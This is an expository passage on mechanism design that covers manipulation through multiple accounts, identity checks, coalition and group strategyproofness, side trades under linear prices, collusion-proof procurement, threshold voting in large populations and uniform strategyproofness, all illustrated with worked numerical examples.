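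This result also applies to mechanisms that rely on people using several accounts. If such a mechanism achieves an outcome in dominant strategies, a mechanism in which everyone reports truthfully from one account achieves the same outcome.

More mechanisms are possible if extra accounts only have to be unprofitable on average, assuming everyone else is honest and uses one account. Pan and colleagues construct a lottery whose price rises with the number of bids. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price is 0.90 with ten bids and about 0.91 with eleven. When at least two bidders are willing to pay the price, one of them wins at random and pays it. Otherwise, the mechanism runs a second-price auction. An extra account improves its owner's odds in the lottery but also raises the price she would pay, and on average she does not gain. The lottery takes place about 26% of the time, even in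 large auctions.

The uniqueness result also fails when there are many identical items and each bidder wants only one. In that case, uniform-price auctions resist manipulation through extra accounts, and so do some rules that occasionally deny an item to a high bidder.

An auction can resist extra accounts without making truthful bidding optimal. As *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) explains, a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, meets Pan and colleagues' condition on extra accounts. If a bidder already bids her full value, a lower bid from another account cannot win, and a higher one can only win at a loss. But she has good reason to bid less than her value. The laboratory market, by contrast, gives a participant little reason to lie about her preferences but a strong reason to open extra accounts.

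### Checking who is who

Where fees and the mechanism's rules are not enough, someone has to check that different accounts belong to different people. Douceur examines how far a computer network can do this without a trusted authority. One method is to make every account solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But an owner with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as 1,000 participants. The accounts also have to solve their puzzles at the same time, or she can reuse one computer for each account in turn.

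Letting accepted accounts vouch for new ones is riskier still. If a new account needs only three others to vouch for it, an owner who gets three accounts accepted can admit as many more as she likes. Douceur concludes that large networks need some authority to certify identities, either explicitly or implicitly, for example through the allocation of internet addresses.

The puzzle test can at least keep an owner's share of a market's accounts small. If her resources stay fixed at 1,000 times the minimum, she can create 1,000 accounts, which is half the total in a market with 1,000 honest participants but only 0.1% in a market with a million. In a mechanism that gives each account an equal budget, she would still have 1,000 budgets to spend.

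## Agreements among separate agents

Members of a coalition must agree on a plan before they can do what an owner of several accounts can do alone. Each member has her own preferences, which the others may not know. She may refuse a plan that helps the group but harms her, or accept it and then report something else.

In the earlier auction, one firm owned television stations A and B. It gained by withholding B because it earned 400 more on A and gave up only 200 on B. If the stations had separate owners, B's owner would lose 200 and A's owner would gain 400 from withholding B, so they could reach a deal only if A's owner paid B's owner between 200 and 400.

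Even when every member gains from an agreement, each may do better by breaking it. In the market with linear demand, suppose 10,000 of a million buyers agree to understate their demand by 0.01 units each. Each gains $0.0001 from the lower price and loses $0.00005 by buying too little. A member who secretly reports the truth avoids that loss and hardly affects the price, so she doubles her net gain. If all members reason this way, the agreement collapses. Someone who owned all 10,000 accounts would not be tempted to break it, because she would count the effect of each report on all her purchases.

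If the members of a coalition know one another's preferences, can pay one another and can enforce their agreement, they can act like a single owner who adds up their payoffs. The limits on the total gain of a principal with k identities then apply to a coalition of k agents. A coalition that cannot make payments is also bound by these limits, but one that can trade goods afterwards may exceed them.

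### Weak and strong group strategyproofness

A rule is *group strategyproof* if no group of agents can benefit by declaring false preferences, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) put it in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*. The definition has two forms, depending on what it means for a group to benefit:

- *Weak:* no joint misreport makes every member better off.
- *Strong:* no joint misreport makes some member better off without making another member worse off.

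A second-price auction of one item meets only the weak form. Suppose Ana values the item at 10 and Ben values it at 8. If Ben bids zero, Ana saves 8 and Ben loses nothing, which violates the strong form. The auction satisfies the weak form because only one person can win the item, so a false report can never benefit two people at once. But if Ana can pay Ben a dollar for his help, both gain.

Some individually strategyproof mechanisms fail even the weak form. Suppose a VCG auction sells two goods. Ana wants only the first and Carla only the second, each valuing hers at 5, and Ben values the pair at 12. Ben wins if everyone is truthful. If Ana and Carla both report 12, they win and pay nothing, because neither woman's participation lowers the total reported value that the other bidders get, which is 12 with or without her.

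Barberà and colleagues give conditions on preferences under which every individually strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) notes that with unrestricted preferences and at least three alternatives, only dictatorship satisfies either requirement.

A group may also fail to notice a profitable lie. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement for groups that know only which outcomes are possible after each joint report. This requirement rules out a lie only if it would be profitable under every mechanism consistent with that knowledge.

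### Side trades and linear prices

A group can profit from otherwise useless lies if its members can trade goods after the mechanism assigns them. In *Markets as Constraints*, Hammond (1987) asked which allocations in a continuum economy survive when any finite group can combine false reports with hidden trades.

Hammond's 2004 survey describes an economy of scholars, who prefer books, and prodigals, who prefer luxuries. Suppose each scholar receives 6 books and 2 luxuries, and each prodigal receives 2 books and 8 luxuries. A scholar's utility from b books and c luxuries is b^(3/4) × c^(1/4), so she prefers her own bundle to a prodigal's and has no reason to misreport her preferences on her own.

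Suppose eleven scholars cooperate. One claims to be prodigal and receives 2 books and 8 luxuries. Each of the other ten gives her half a book for 0.6 luxuries and is slightly better off as a result. She ends up with 7 books and 2 luxuries, one more book than if she had told the truth.

A scholar gains from the lie because the prodigal bundle is more valuable. At the margin, she is willing to trade books and luxuries one for one, and at that rate the scholarly bundle is worth 8 and the prodigal bundle 10. Side trades let her collect the difference without consuming luxuries she does not want.

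*Linear prices* prevent this. They charge everyone the same amount for each unit of a good, with no quantity discounts or surcharges. If everyone faces the same linear prices and no one's budget depends on her private type, no finite group can make all its members better off. In a 1998 restatement, Hammond gives a short proof:

1. A truthful member receives the best bundle she can afford, so any bundle she would like better must cost more than her budget.
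2. If she lies, the mechanism still gives her a bundle that costs no more than her budget.
3. To end up better off, she must therefore receive goods in side trades that are worth more, at the official prices, than the goods she gives away.
4. Every member would have to receive more value than she gives away, which is impossible when they trade only with one another.

Conversely, under mild conditions, linear prices must exist if no finite group can profit. The proof starts with the set of all side trades that would make someone better off after some report she could make. If some combination of these trades cancelled out, a group with the right number of people of each type could carry them out without needing anything from outside. A continuum has enough people of every type to form such a group.

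If no such group can profit, no combination of these trades cancels out. By a standard theorem about convex sets, there are then prices at which none of the trades has a negative cost. At these prices, any two bundles a person could get by making different reports must have the same value. Otherwise she could claim the more valuable bundle and trade it for something better.

This result does not assume that the allocation is efficient. If a mechanism treats everyone alike and people can trade all the goods, immunity to manipulation by finite groups implies an essentially competitive outcome. Prices can still be nonlinear for goods that people cannot resell, such as haircuts. For other goods, the possibility of side trades limits how a designer can redistribute wealth, which explains the title of Hammond's 1987 paper.

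A finite group in a continuum of agents has no weight, so it cannot change prices. In a finite market, a group may be able to profit by changing prices, even if prices are linear.

### Suppliers who can pay one another

Hagen (2023) studies the finite case in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*. A buyer purchases identical units from several suppliers, and each additional unit costs a supplier more to make than the one before. Hagen calls a mechanism *reallocation-proof* if no group can gain from a joint misreport, even when its members can exchange money and units afterwards. The only reallocation-proof mechanisms are those in which the buyer sets a price per unit in advance and each supplier sells as many units as she likes at that price. The buyer may add lump-sum payments that do not depend on the reports.

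The first of two reasons for this is that suppliers must be unable to affect one another's payoffs. Suppose a change in Ben's report would benefit Ana. We can divide the change into many small steps. In a strategyproof mechanism, Ben's losses from misreporting by one step at a time add up to almost nothing as the steps shrink, while Ana's total gain stays the same. At some step, Ana must therefore gain more than Ben loses, so she can bribe him to misreport.

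Second, all suppliers must face the same price for an additional unit. If Ana could sell another unit for $12 and Ben could sell one for only $8, Ben would lose money by selling a unit that cost him $10 to make. But Ana could pay him $11 to make it and sell it under her own name, so each would gain a dollar.

If suppliers can coordinate their reports but cannot exchange money or units, the price can depend on the reports. Hagen shows that every anonymous, uniform-price mechanism that is strongly group strategyproof gives suppliers the same payoffs as the following procedure. The buyer announces one price for each possible number of remaining suppliers, and the price never rises as suppliers leave. Anyone unwilling to sell at the current price leaves, and this repeats until everyone who remains accepts the price.

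For example, three suppliers can make one unit each, at costs of $4, $6 and $11. The buyer offers $10 per unit if all three take part, $7 if two do and $5 if only one does. The third supplier rejects $10, and the other two accept $7, for gains of $3 and $1. If the third supplier had pretended to accept, all three would have sold at $10. The other two would have gained $3 more each, but she would have lost $1. Without payments she has no reason to help, but the others could pay her $2 out of their extra $6 to do so.

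Even when suppliers cannot pay one another, no mechanism that is group strategyproof in the strong sense can always buy a given quantity from the cheapest suppliers. If suppliers are also free to stay out, the buyer gets nothing when costs are high enough.

These results rule out even the smallest gain from collusion. A uniform-price auction allows some gain however large the market is, but the gain may be tiny when the colluding group is small and prices respond smoothly.

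### Voting in a large population

Every anonymous voting rule is SP-L, so individual incentives do little to narrow the choice of rule for decisions that affect everyone. *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Hellwig 2021) studies a continuum of people, where every such rule is exactly strategyproof for individuals, even one that provides less of a public good when everyone wants more of it.

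Groups can change the outcome, so group strategyproofness is a much stricter test. Hellwig applies the weak form to *single-peaked* preferences, where each person has an ideal outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Setting aside people who are indifferent between neighbouring outcomes, the only rules that satisfy it are series of threshold votes. Starting from the lowest outcome, people vote on whether to move up to the next one. The process stops at the first step where support is below the required share, and the required share must not decrease from one step to the next.

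Suppose a town can spend 10, 20 or 30 million dollars on a park. Moving from 10 to 20 requires 50% support, and moving from 20 to 30 requires 60%. If 30% of residents want to spend 10 million, 35% want 20 and 35% want 30, then 70% support the first increase but only 35% support the second, so the town spends 20 million. Residents who want 30 million already vote for both increases, and those who want 10 already vote against both, so neither group can gain by lying.

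Now suppose the town can spend any amount up to 100 million and chooses the average of the residents' reported ideal amounts. With truthful reports, it spends 20.5 million. No resident can change the average alone, but if everyone who wants 30 million reports about 57 million, the average rises to 30 million.

The required share cannot fall from one increase to the next, because a group could then gain by misreporting what it wants. Suppose the first increase, from 10 million to 20 million, needed 60% support and the second, to 30 million, needed only 40%. If half the residents want 10 and half want 30, the first increase fails but the second has enough support. Suppose the rule chooses 10 in this case. Now replace the residents who want 10 with others who want 20 but prefer 10 to 30. Both increases have enough support, so the town spends 30 million, but the new residents can bring spending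 down to 10 by pretending to want 10. If the rule instead chose 30 in the original case, residents who want 20 but prefer 30 to 10 could replace those who want 30, and could raise spending from 10 to 30 by pretending to want 30.

Group strategyproofness also prevents a rule from always maximising total benefit. In Hellwig's example, the best level of a public good depends on the average strength of people's preferences, while votes show how many people want more. A suitable voting threshold can correct for this difference if the designer knows the shape of the distribution of preference strength. The right threshold is 5/9 when the density rises linearly from zero and 4/9 when it falls linearly to zero, so no single threshold works for every distribution.

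Hervé Moulin's 1980 result implies that individual and group strategyproofness coincide when there are finitely many voters with single-peaked preferences. In a continuum, the two conditions differ because a single voter has no influence. The strong form of group strategyproofness would be too strict here. Hellwig notes that once some people are indifferent between outcomes, only rules that always choose the same outcome satisfy it.

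Hellwig also argues that large coalitions cannot rely on side payments. If a coalition is so large that no single member's stated preferences affect its plan, each member will state whatever preferences earn her the largest payment. Every member must therefore receive the same payment, and since the payments must add up to zero, each payment is zero. Hagen's suppliers avoid this problem because the definition of reallocation-proofness lets them choose reports and payments as if they knew one another's costs.

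### Many small lies without an agreement

People can also change the outcome together without any agreement. If lying barely hurts the person who does it, many may lie out of habit, on bad advice or to save effort.

Suppose each of the million buyers in the linear market understates her demand by 0.01 units. If the other reports stay fixed, this costs her about $0.00005, or 0.01% of her surplus. Together, the understatements lower the price by one cent and cost the seller $10,000. A common habit of understating demand can therefore move the price, whereas random mistakes in both directions would mostly cancel out.

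SP-L does not rule this out, because it only limits each agent's own gain. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* points out that such criteria do not guarantee that truthful reporting is exactly optimal for any positive fraction of agents, and that the outcome may change a lot even if only a small fraction misreport.

The paper therefore proposes *uniform strategyproofness*. This requires that, for any ε > 0, in every large enough market, whatever the agents' preferences and the supply of each good, no agent can improve her lottery by misreporting, with probability at least 1 − ε over the mechanism's own random choices. An agent cannot improve her lottery if, for every bundle x, reporting truthfully gives her at least as high a chance as misreporting of getting something she likes at least as much as x.

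The definition is slightly weaker than truth being a dominant strategy for all agents at once, which is how the paper describes it. The random draws that make lying useless may depend on what the agents report, so a draw that makes lying useless for one list of reports may let someone gain by lying under another.

The paper applies the definition to its random-grid mechanism, which rounds the number of agents of each type to grid points τ√n apart, where τ is the number of types and n is the number of agents. One false report changes a count by at most one, so it can affect the rounded numbers only if a count is right next to a grid point. The probability that any count is this close is at most 3/√n, or 3% with 10,000 agents. If no count is, no single agent's report can change prices, so each agent does best to report truthfully.

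The proof does not cover the case where nobody has a certain type. Because zero is always on the grid, a single agent who reports that type can change its rounded count. Leaving zero off the grid restores the incentive guarantee.

### What this implies for coalitions

Uniform strategyproofness covers only one agent lying at a time, but the same calculation works for groups. Together, k agents can change each count by at most k. The probability that any group of k agents can change the rounded numbers is therefore at most (2k + 1)/√n, provided that zero is off the grid.

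| Number of agents (n) | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 20% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.21% | 2.0% |

With this grid, the protection holds if k grows more slowly than √n. For larger groups whose share still shrinks to zero, the designer would need a coarser grid.

When a group cannot change the rounded numbers, it cannot change prices. Each member's lottery then depends only on her own report, so members cannot help each other within the mechanism, though they may still be able to afterwards.

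Suppose every course at a university costs 50 tokens, and Ana and Ben each have between 100 and 149 tokens. Ana wants only course A, while Ben wants A, B and C but can afford only two. Ana can report that she wants A and C, then give her place in C to Ben. She loses nothing, because leftover tokens are worthless to her. If Ben pays her $5, both gain, however many students there are. Token prices are linear, but Hammond's argument does not apply because the students also exchange dollars, which have no price in tokens. The university has to forbid transfers of places to prevent such deals.

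Echenique and colleagues' guarantee for markets close to a reference economy also covers only one agent lying at a time. If few enough agents lie, the market stays close to that economy, and reporting truthfully remains nearly optimal for everyone else.

Their reasoning also suggests that if a joint misreport keeps the market near the reference economy, each liar can gain only a little, unless the liars trade or pay one another afterwards. Near that economy, the lottery for each type is close to a fixed lottery, and nobody prefers another type's fixed lottery to her own.
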